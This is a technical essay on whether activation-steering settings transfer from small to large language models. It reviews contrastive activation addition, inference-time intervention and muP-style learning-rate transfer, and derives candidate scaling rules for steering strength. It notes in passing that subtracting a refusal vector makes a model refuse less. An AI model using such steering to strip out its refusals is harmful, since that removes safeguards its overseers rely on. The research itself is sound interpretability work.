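# Can activation-steering settings be transferred predictably from small language models to large ones?

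## What has to be chosen when a model is steered, and what would it mean to transfer the choice?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or changing the prompt. As the model runs, a short piece of code adds a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Adding a vector associated with refusing requests makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often. Researchers have also steered models towards honesty, compassion and various personality traits in this way.

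Steering a model requires choosing how hard to push, at which layer, and on how many parts of the model at once. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe how too weak a push never produces the behaviour, while too strong a push makes the model's performance collapse. There is little theory to guide these choices, so people search for settings that work, and they usually search again on each new model. Engineers who train models can partly avoid a similar search. Under the maximal update parametrization (muP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with model size, the best learning rate stays nearly fixed as a model gets wider, so they can tune it on a small model. It is unclear whether steering has anything comparable.

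### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as a running sum. Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. At any point, the vector therefore equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Its number of coordinates is the model's width, *d*, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The number of layers is the model's depth, *L*, which is 96 in GPT-3, for example.

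The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever is added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering at one layer can therefore affect all the layers above.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, often on only 64 or 128 coordinates each. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, so editing one head leaves the others in that layer unchanged.

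One more detail matters a good deal for strength. In the "pre-norm" design, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives as the current standard, a block does not receive the residual stream *x* as it stands. It receives a normalized copy, rescaled to a standard size:

*x* ← *x* + Block(Norm(*x*))

The block thus responds to the direction of the residual stream and barely to its length. The stream itself is not normalized between blocks, so it can grow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that in pre-norm models the variance of the stream rises steeply with depth once training is under way. Some families, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, depart from the standard design by normalizing each block's output before adding it to the stream. In models that normalize both input and output, Kim and colleagues measured much slower growth.

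### Two ways to steer

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. It starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. Each question yields a pair of prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. The experimenter runs both prompts through the model, records the residual stream at the answer letter in some layer *ℓ*, and subtracts one from the other. Averaging over all *N* pairs gives the steering vector:

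*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(question, answer with the behaviour) − *a*(question, answer without it)]

where *a* stands for the activation at layer *ℓ*. This is a difference of means. Because the two prompts share everything but the letter, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, take the further precaution of randomizing which letter stands for the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might only encode "A rather than B".

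To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

The multiplier *α* is the raw steering strength. On Llama 2 13B, with the vector added at layer 13, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the model gave to "corrigible" answers, in which an AI consents to being changed. It was 0.45 at *α* = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at *α* = +1. For sycophantic answers, the probabilities at the same three settings were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered them. Larger multipliers made free-form text noticeably worse, so the team restricted the range.

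Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a few months older and acts on attention heads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They made 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head, they recorded the activation at the last token and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs held back from training.

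They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top *K*. For each of these they computed a direction *θ*, running from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation *σ* of the head's activations along that direction. While the model writes, the method shifts each chosen head at every new token:

head activation ← head activation + *ασθ*

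All other heads stay unchanged. An *α* of 15 means a push of fifteen standard deviations, and since *σ* comes from the head itself, a head with larger activations gets a larger push. Li and colleagues wrote that they had no theoretical argument for the best *K* or *α*. They swept both and settled on 48 heads for this model. As strength increased, their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell, partly because a model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

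### Strength, layer and component count

Both methods require a choice of strength, layer and component count. In ITI, the layer setting is the set of layers that contain the chosen heads. The component count is the number of heads, neurons or layers that the intervention edits. CAA usually edits one layer, but the main experiments of *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) add one vector at layers 15 to 20 and another at layers 16 to 21. An operating point is a particular choice of layer, strength and component count.

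A toy residual stream with two coordinates shows what each setting does. Suppose there are two contrast pairs. In the first, the activations are (10, 4) with the behaviour and (9, 1) without it, a difference of (1, 3). In the second, they are (9, 2) and (10, 1), a difference of (−1, 1). The average difference is *v* = (0, 2), because the changes in the first coordinate, which were unrelated to the behaviour, cancel out. Suppose a new prompt then produces the residual stream (10, 0). Since the next block normalizes its input, the effect of adding *v* depends on how far it turns this vector.

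| Operating point | Stream before | Total added | Stream after | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1, one layer | (10, 0) | (0, 2) | (10, 2) | 11° |
| Strength 5, one layer | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 45° |
| Strength 5, a later layer with a stream four times as long | (40, 0) | (0, 10) | (40, 10) | 14° |
| Strength 1, five successive layers | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 45° |

The same raw strength of 5 turns the residual stream by 45° at one layer and by 14° at another. Relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, is easier to compare. It is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The example uses the same *v* at both layers, but in practice one would compute a new vector at the later layer, and it might well be longer. The bottom row assumes that the layers in between write nothing, and it gives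 the same result as a single push five times as strong. Editing five heads would also give that result if all five wrote in the same direction. If they wrote in five perpendicular directions, which would require a wider model than this one, the total would have length √5 × 2, or about 4.5, instead of 10.

The settings therefore interact, which affects searches in practice. When Li and colleagues edited every head in LLaMA-7B instead of a selected few, the best *α* fell from 20 to 5. The extra heads were also worse ones, so the count alone may not explain the drop. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer first, at a constant multiplier, then varied the multiplier at that layer. They list this as a limitation because another layer might have done better at a different multiplier.

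Searching jointly avoids that problem but takes more runs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, count 22 layers times 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs, for one behaviour on one model. Testing four values for the component count as well would raise the total to 440. The number of runs also grows with the model's depth. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, swept all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B at five strengths for plain addition, or 400 combinations. Testing each combination on all 112 of their honesty test prompts would produce 44,800 responses, and a second language model has to grade every one. Each response also takes more compute on a large model, so searching on a small model of the same family would save a lot of compute if its result held for the large one.

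Some choices outside these three settings can also spoil a comparison between models. One is which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to deceive, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100. Adding the honesty vector at the same layer (26) and strength (4) raised the score to 75 when they steered all tokens, including the prompt, but to only 38 when they steered just the response.

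The scoring rule must also be chosen. Herbster and colleagues look for the strongest honesty or compassion that keeps coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, mostly take the strongest effect that keeps both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85%. A stricter floor will tend to favour weaker steering, even with the same model and vector.

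### Four grades of transfer

People can mean quite different things when they say that a setting "transfers". Suppose a search on a small model with 30 layers picks layer 12, and the large model has 80 layers. From strongest to weakest, the possibilities are:

1. *The same value works.* Layer 12 is also best, or near enough, in the large model. Nobody has to search.
2. *A formula converts the value.* Perhaps the best layer keeps its relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers. Then 12/30 = 0.4, and the layer to use is 0.4 × 80 = 32. There is still no search, though a formula may need a cheap measurement on the large model, such as the typical length of its residual stream.
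3. *The same search range works.* The best layer lies somewhere between 30% and 50% of the way up, which means layers 24 to 40. Someone still has to try 17 layers, and with five strengths that is 85 runs in place of 400.
4. *Only the search procedure carries over.* The large model needs the full sweep. What the small model contributed is a tested recipe for running and scoring it.

Each grade applies to one setting. Because the grade depends on units, it has to be given for the raw setting, meaning the layer index or the number that multiplies the vector. Xenos and colleagues scale their steering vectors to length one and set the strength as a fraction of each token's activation length. If one fraction suited every model, the raw strength would still differ between models, so the case would count as conversion by formula. They tuned the strength separately for each concept, rather than using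 a single fraction.

Most published practice falls near the bottom of the scale. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B models and sweeps every layer again at each size, so only the procedure carries over. Herbster and colleagues used the same search range for strength, from 1 to 5, for plain addition on both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For the layer, however, they state that "a new model requires its own sweep" and advise concentrating that sweep on the middle of the network. Reusing a range does not show that the best value always falls inside it.

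Examples of reusing the exact value are easier to find across tasks than across models. Li and colleagues took the heads, directions and strength they had found on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The model was always LLaMA-7B, so these tests did not involve the changes in width, depth and activation sizes that come with moving to a larger model.

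A value can also land well on a larger model by luck. For the transfer to be of use to someone who has not yet run the search, it has to come with a limit on what it might cost. Let *S*(*p*) be the score of the large model at operating point *p*, let *p*\* be the point that a full search on that model would find, and let *p*′ be the point carried over from the small one. The price of not searching again is

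*S*(*p*\*) − *S*(*p*′)

If the full search would have reached a score of 80 and the borrowed setting reaches 76, the shortfall is 4 points. A setting transfers predictably when we can put an upper bound on this shortfall before running the full search. Where only a range transfers, *p*′ is the best point inside that range.

The definition is modelled on one from the theory of training. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, define a "transfer suboptimality gap" as the extra loss of an infinitely wide network trained with the best settings of a narrower one. Such comparisons require everything else to stay equal. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) uses the same gap and compares only networks trained for the same number of updates. The equivalent for steering is to keep the behaviour,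 the test questions, the steered tokens and the scoring rule fixed.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that, under their smoothness assumptions, the gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the two best settings, so halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter. If a steering score had a broad, rounded peak, small errors would matter similarly little, and even a rough conversion rule might be good enough. But steering scores may not have that shape on both sides of the peak. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion with plain addition, the best layer was 29, and beyond layer 30 coherence degraded severely at high strengths. A formula that picked a layer two or three too late could therefore lower the score far more than one that picked a layer equally too early.

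## How do training settings transfer from small models to large ones?

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, over many thousands of small steps. Each step is meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The learning rate, *η*, sets how far the weights move per step. The loss falls too slowly if the rate is too low and grows sharply if it is too high. The best value lies in between, as it does for steering strength, and the direct way to find it is to train the model several times at different rates.

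Tuning the largest models directly costs too much. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a cheaper procedure called muTransfer. Researchers set up the large model under muP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. Yang and Hu had proposed muP for plain gradient descent in an earlier paper, and the 2022 paper worked out the version for Adam, the kind of optimizer that most language models use.

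The same paper uses a toy problem to show what a parametrization does. We add up *n* random numbers with mean zero and typical size 1, then multiply the sum by a constant *c*, chosen so that the result also has a typical size of 1. Positive and negative numbers partly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √*n*, and the best *c* is 1/√*n*. That is 1/16 for *n* = 256 and 1/64 for *n* = 4,096, so reusing the small problem's *c* in the large one gives a result four times too big. But if we write *c* = *b*/√*n* and tune *b* instead, the best *b* is 1 in both problems.

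### Why the best learning rate drifts with width

The standard parametrization, the default in common software, shrinks the initial weights as a network gets wider but does not adjust the learning rate to match. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. On the widest network, the narrowest network's best rate either gave very bad results or made training fail. When they copied settings from a small translation model to a 40-million-parameter version four times as wide, training diverged.

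The cause is that random sums grow more slowly than aligned sums. A hidden matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns turns an input vector *x* into an output *Wx*. Each output coordinate is a sum of *d* products, each a weight times an input coordinate. Before training, the weights are random, so the products have random signs and their sum grows only in proportion to √*d*.

Unlike random entries, the entries of an update to the matrix correlate with *x*, because the optimizer computes the update from inputs much like those the matrix will receive next. The products therefore tend to share a sign, and their sum grows like *d*. Adam also divides each entry of the gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly *η* per step at any width. At a fixed learning rate, a network twice as wide therefore changes its outputs about twice as much per step.

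### The muP rule for one hidden matrix

The fix comes from two requirements. The coordinates of every activation should keep a constant typical size as *d* grows, and each step should change them by a constant amount. For the hidden matrix, with input coordinates of typical size 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Initial weights.* If each weight has typical size *w*, an output coordinate has typical size *w*√*d*. It stays at 1 if *w* = 1/√*d*.
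2. *Updates.* If each weight moves by *η*, an output coordinate changes by about *κηd*, where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the update lines up with the input.
3. *Learning rate.* If *κ* does not depend on width, the change stays constant only when *η* is proportional to 1/*d*.

Going from width 256 to 4,096 multiplies *d* by 16, so the learning rate must fall by a factor of 16. The table starts from a rate of 0.001 and assumes perfect alignment (*κ* = 1).

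| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same rate | Width 4,096, muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Typical initial weight | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Typical output coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in that coordinate per step | 0.256 | 4.096 | 0.256 |
| Change in a weight, relative to its size | 1.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

With the old learning rate, a single step changes the wide layer's output by four times its own size. Under muP, the step has the same effect as it does in the narrow layer.

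The embedding table, which supplies the starting vector for each token, does not sum over *d* inputs, so its learning rate stays constant as *d* grows. The output weights take a rate proportional to 1/*d*, like the hidden weights, but also start out smaller. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole model therefore does not work, because in a wide network a rate low enough for the hidden layers would leave the embeddings almost untrained. A standard transformer of width 8,192 did worse than its muP counterpart even with its single learning rate tuned.

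The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the two widths in the table. The target was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. Yang, Hu and colleagues shrank the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and ran a random search on that model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the target once. With the settings from that search, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not explain the whole gap, because the rerun also used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different form of attention.

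### A proof for linear networks

These results rested on experiments and on heuristic arguments about very wide networks. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate settles down, for a simplified network:

*f*(*x*) = *V*ᵀ *W*_L ⋯ *W*₂ *W*₁ *W*₀ *x*

This is a chain of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Training changes only the *L* square matrices in the middle, while *W*₀ and *V* keep their random initial values. Each step uses plain gradient descent on the squared error over the whole dataset.

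The best learning rate for a network of a given width is the one that gives the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps. Hayou defines transfer as the convergence of this rate to a positive constant as width grows. The constant must be positive because a network with a learning rate of zero learns nothing. Hayou proves that the best rate converges this way under muP after any fixed number of steps, if the data meet a mild condition and the limiting loss curve has only one minimum. Under the standard parametrization, the best rate after one step shrinks to zero as width grows.

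The proof uses the fact that the output of a linear network, after any number of steps, is a polynomial in *η*. As the network widens, the coefficients of this polynomial converge to fixed numbers. The loss curve therefore converges too, and so does the position of its minimum. After one step only the linear term survives, which makes the curve a parabola and gives an exact limit:

*η*_∞ = (*m*/*L*) · *y*ᵀ*Ky* / ‖*Ky*‖²

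Here *m* is the number of training examples, *y* lists their target outputs, and *K* contains the inner products between their inputs, divided by the input dimension. With one example whose input coordinates have size 1, the formula reduces to 1/*L*. The best rate then doesn't depend on width, but doubling the number of layers halves it.

The theorem does not cover transformers, nonlinear networks or Adam. But Hayou's experiments showed the same stability across widths in networks with a simple nonlinearity, trained with Adam.

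### Depth

The residual stream is itself a sum over layers, so random and aligned sums matter here as well. In an untrained model, the outputs of *L* layers are unrelated and their sum grows like √*L*. The changes that training makes to them tend to line up, so their combined effect grows like *L*. Most proposals for depth therefore multiply each block's output by a factor that shrinks with depth:

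*x* ← *x* + *L*^(−*γ*) · Block(*x*)

The exponent *γ* has to be at least 0.5, to keep the residual stream from growing too large in deep models, and at most 1. It determines the learning rate *η*, because each block should contribute about 1/*L* of the total change, so *L*^(−*γ*) times *η* must be proportional to 1/*L*. For Adam, this makes *η* proportional to *L*^(*γ*−1). If a model becomes 64 times deeper, *γ* = 1 divides each block's output by 64 and leaves the learning rate unchanged, while *γ* = 0.5 divides both by 8.

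Researchers disagree about which exponent *γ* gives transfer. Yang, Yu, Zhu and Hayou, who introduced Depth-muP in 2023, favoured 0.5 because it lets layers learn more diverse features, but argued that no exponent gives true transfer when a block contains several matrices in a row, as transformer blocks do. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths with *γ* = 1 but changed with *γ* = 0.5. Their version, CompleteP, needed 11.8% less compute than muP to reach the same loss for a well-proportioned model with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, and 34.4% less for a very narrow one with 179 layers.

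Their explanation concerns blocks with two matrices in a row. When training changes both matrices, the change in the block's output has one part that is linear in the updates and another that contains their product. The ratio of the product part to the linear part scales with depth as *L*^(*γ*−1). This ratio is the same at every depth when *γ* = 1, but when *γ* = 0.5 it shrinks as 1/√*L*, falling by seven-eighths between 2 and 128 layers. Because a shallow model's best learning rate depends on both parts, it then becomes a poor guide to the best rate for a deep model.

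The experiment behind this explanation did not replicate, though the explanation is plausible. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found transfer across depth with both exponents, and 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss on the largest model. The transformers tested had an extra normalization inside attention (query-key normalization, or QK-norm), but transfer survived when it was removed. The paper also notes that the code released with CompleteP applied one of Adam's constants to the embeddings in a way that CompleteP's creators had recommended against. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) describes transfer with *γ* = 1 as apparently uncontested and transfer with other values as unsettled.

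A depth exponent also applies only within the training recipe it belongs to. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a learning rate proportional to depth^(−3/2) for networks trained by gradient descent whose initial residual-branch weights shrink with depth. The paper's experiments on image networks and transformers matched this exponent. Under this rule, a model 64 times deeper would need a learning rate 512 times lower, while CompleteP would leave the rate unchanged. Both rules can be right because the two recipes set up the network differently.

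### Modules, batch size and training length

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned learning rates, weight decay, initial weights and Adam's constants separately for 13 types of module in a model with 50 million parameters. The same model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss when all modules shared the best single group of settings. The separate settings still sped up training by 27% when transferred to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The benefit shrank with scale, and the researchers could not tell whether imperfect transfer was the cause.

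Some of these settings also varied from layer to layer. The team transferred them to a deeper model by interpolating over relative depth, which assumes that each setting follows the same smooth curve from the first layer to the last in both models.

Batch size, the amount of text used in each training step, needs its own correction. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, and a mathematical model of training as a random process suggests that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. The best rate transferred between batch sizes with this correction but drifted without it.

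Training length is harder to adjust for, because muP has no rule for it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, increased the number of steps, and found that the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. A run 16 times as long would therefore need about a quarter of the learning rate. When they instead added training data by enlarging the batches, keeping the number of steps fixed, the best rate barely changed.

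Two other groups measured a slower decline. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as tokens^(−1/3) in transformers that normalize both weights and activations. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports an exponent of −0.32 for a different optimizer, measured on a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens. Over that 16-fold range, the fitted best rate falls to about 41% of its starting value, rather than the 25% that an exponent of −1/2 would give. When the experimenters left out one training length and predicted its best rate from the others, they were off by 1.5% on average. But they had no theory from which they could have derived the exponent in advance.

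### The correction that weight decay needs

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, usually by a fraction *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the decay coefficient. *Tensor Programs V* listed it among the settings that do not transfer, because the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the model. Later work gave weight decay a more important role.

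The third step of the muP derivation relied on an alignment that does not change with width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested that assumption while training language models of the LLaMA design. They write the relative change in a layer's output as a product:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

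The alignment ratio compares how well the update lines up with the inputs to how well the weights do. Under muP's assumptions, the ratio at the start of training is √*d*, or 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. muP compensates by making the relative weight change smaller in the wide layer, at 0.4% compared with 1.6% in the narrow one, as the table above shows. Multiplying the alignment ratio by the relative weight change gives 25.6% in both layers.

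In practice, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths that Kosson and colleagues compared. From then on, a wide model with muP's smaller relative updates learns too slowly. Kosson and colleagues attribute the failure to batches that are large relative to the model's width, whereas the theory behind muP assumes that width approaches infinity.

Weight decay can repair this. Late in training, the shrinking from weight decay balances the growth from updates, and the relative change in the weights settles at a value proportional to √(*ηλ*). If muP divides *η* by 16, the relative change drops to a quarter when *λ* is fixed, but stays the same when *λ* is multiplied by 16. Several groups had already noticed that learning rates transferred well only when *λ* was raised in this way. With *λ* raised, muP's scaling matters mainly early in training, when it gives wide models a gentler start. Kosson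 and colleagues could largely replace it with a stronger warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, also find that weight decay must grow with width, but more slowly. They aim to keep a layer's gain (the size of its output divided by the size of its input) constant as width grows. In their measurements, the most a weight matrix stretches any input scaled as √(*η*/*λ*) · *d*^0.75. When *η* is proportional to 1/*d*, this maximum stretch stays constant only if *λ* grows like √*d*, a factor of 4 in the running example.

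Other designs remove weight decay by holding the weights at a fixed length, which also changes the width rule. Shigida and colleagues measured partial alignment in such a model and derived a rate proportional to *d*^(−3/4). The *Hypersphere Optimization* recipe needs no explicit correction for width. The table lists what each recipe prescribes for the hidden matrices when width grows from 256 to 4,096.

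| Recipe | Learning rate | Weight decay | What it aims to keep constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP as first published | ÷ 16 | no rule | change in a layer's output, early in training |
| Kosson and colleagues | ÷ 16 | × 16 | relative change in a layer's output, throughout training |
| Fan and colleagues | ÷ 16 | × 4 | a layer's gain |
| Shigida and colleagues | ÷ 8 | none | size of activations and updates, under partial alignment |
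| *Hypersphere Optimization* | unchanged | none | length of each weight matrix and relative size of its updates |

### Derived rules against fitted ones

An engineer can also skip the derivation, find the best learning rate at several small scales, and extrapolate the trend. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this approach with muTransfer. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. After sweeping seven learning rates on models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted

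*η* ∝ *N*^(−0.22) · *D*^(−0.35)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For muTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and the initial weights on a 2-billion-parameter model and added published corrections for depth, weight decay and training length. Then they trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens using each method.

The fitted rule outperformed muTransfer at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muTransfer. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

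Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures have removed much of the problem that muP was meant to solve. In their models, activations did not blow up with width under the standard parametrization until they removed QK-norm from the attention-score calculation. Giving the embeddings, hidden layers and other parts their own learning rates made almost no difference, with losses within 0.01 of each other.

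The result is stronger evidence against the combined set of transfer rules than against any single rule. The 4-billion-parameter model differed from its small counterpart only in width, so the depth rule cannot explain the gap there, but the rule for training length might. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who proposed that rule, had tested it only with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and they warned that it might not hold for other schedules. Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant for most of training.

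Transfer worked better in another large test from 2026. *Hypersphere Optimization* tuned one learning rate on a model with 208 million active parameters and transferred it up to a budget of 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The resulting model needed 1.58 times less compute than a strong baseline that used a variant of muP with scaled weight decay. The recipe combines both approaches, using theoretical rules for width and depth and a fitted exponent for the number of tokens.

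### What transfer depends on

All of these successes involve a controlled family of models, in which the small and large versions share an architecture and a dataset and differ only along dimensions for which a scaling rule exists. Yang, Hu and colleagues caution that settings tuned for one family may not suit other data or tasks. Even within a family, they found that transfer generally required a minimum width of about 256, a minimum depth of about 4 and at least about 5,000 training steps. Transfer across depth failed in transformers that normalize after each addition to the residual stream instead of before. Engineers who train their own models can plan for these conditions, but someone who steers a published model has to use whatever family its developers released.

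Transfer also requires a quantity worth holding constant, because the scaling rule follows from that choice. The recipes in the last table differ partly because their designers chose different quantities and partly because they measured different alignments. Theory alone does not determine which quantity is right. Kosson and colleagues describe their choice as a heuristic without guarantees, and they support it by showing that learning rates transfer when that quantity is held constant.

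Finally, the learning rate that minimizes loss has to settle near its limit while models are still small. For the simplest case, a single training step, Hayou's theorem shows that the distance between the best rate at width *d* and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*d*. Tuning on a network 16 times as wide therefore cuts the bound on that distance to a quarter. If the extra loss from missing the best rate grows with the square of the distance, as Ghosh and colleagues assume for smooth curves, the bound on the extra loss falls to a sixteenth.

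Transfer is also easier when the loss is less sensitive to the learning rate. Dey and colleagues found that the loss was much less sensitive when they trained each model on an amount of data suited to its size, so a small error in the transferred rate raised the loss only slightly.

Transfer saves work, though, only if the loss keeps improving with model size after the best learning rate has settled. Otherwise the small model would already perform as well as the large one, and there would be no need to train the large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues observed that the best settings converge at modest widths while the loss keeps improving, and they left the reason as an open problem.

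## What would the same reasoning predict for steering strength?

muP starts from a choice about what should stay the same as a model widens: the typical size of each activation coordinate, and the typical change that a training step makes to it. Steering changes activations too, so similar reasoning can predict how strength should depend on width. It leads to two different rules, depending on how the model represents the behaviour. What follows is a derivation from definitions and stated assumptions, not an established result.

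### Two rules for width

Suppose the coordinates of the residual stream have typical size *r* at every width *d*. Its squared length is a sum of *d* squares, each about *r*², so its length is about *r*√*d*. muP is designed to produce this scaling. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) includes it in the definition of feature learning, and *LpWM* (2026), which applies muP to networks that model an environment, adds that training updates to the activations should also grow in length as √*d*.

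Now suppose that a concept affects the whole stream, so that when a text shows the behaviour, every coordinate moves by about the same amount *s*, whatever the width. The difference-of-means vector then has length *s*√*d*, which grows in proportion to the stream's length. Adding the vector once moves the stream by a fraction *s*/*r* of its length, which doesn't depend on *d*. Under this fixed-fraction rule, the best relative strength on a narrow model is also the best on a wide one.

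Alternatively, later layers may read the concept along a single direction and respond when a push is large compared with the background variation along it. The squared length of the stream, *r*²*d*, divides among *d* perpendicular directions. If it divides evenly, each direction receives *r*², so the background along any one direction has typical size *r* at every width. A push *k* times that size has length *kr*. Under this fixed-length rule, the push keeps the same length as width increases, and its relative strength falls as *k*/√*d*.

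The table takes *r* = 1 and supposes that a search at width 4,096 found a best push of length 16.

| | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192, fixed fraction | Width 8,192, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 64 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Length of the best push | 16 | 22.6 | 16 |
| Relative strength | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Turn, if the push is perpendicular | 14° | 14° | 10° |

A LessWrong post, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, proposes the second rule. The recipe scales the steering vector to length one, measures the mean length of the residual stream at each layer on a small set of prompts, and sets

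*α* = mean length of the stream / √*d*

with an optional multiplier on top. The argument is geometric. When we project a vector onto a random direction, the result has a typical size of the vector's length divided by √*d*. The formula therefore makes the push as large as the stream's typical component along an arbitrary direction, which is *r* in the notation above. The relative strength comes to 1/√*d*, or 1.6% at width 4,096 and 1.1% at width 8,192, and a multiplier of 16 reproduces the fixed-length figures in the table. The weak point is the word "random". A model may vary far more along a direction that it uses than along an arbitrary one, and the real background would then be larger than *r*.

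Xenos and colleagues scale by the length of the stream without dividing by √*d*, and they write that their relative strength means the same thing at every layer and in every model. This is true by definition for the size of the edit, but as a claim about the edit's effect it would be the fixed-fraction rule. Within one model √*d* is a constant that a multiplier can absorb, so dividing by it makes a difference only when comparing models of different widths.

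In practice, people set the multiplier on an unscaled difference of means, and its best value depends on how both the vector's length and the required push change with width. Suppose the vector has length 8 at width 4,096 and the best multiplier is 2. If the vector and the required push both grow as √*d*, the vector has length 11.3 in the wide model and the best multiplier is still 2. It is also 2 if neither grows. It falls to 1.4 if only the vector grows, and rises to 2.8 if only the required push grows. So an experimenter who computes a fresh vector on the large model and reuses the old multiplier could succeed whether both grow or neither does, and the success would not show which is true.

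### What would tell the rules apart

Which rule applies depends on how many neurons read the concept, and how strongly. In a layer with *d* neurons, let *c* be the weight that a neuron gives to a steering direction of length one. Pushing the stream by a length *p* along that direction changes the neuron's input by *cp*. Under muP, the lengths of the layer's input and output both grow as √*d*, so the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch any input has to stay constant as *d* grows. This caps the sum of *c*² over all the neurons.

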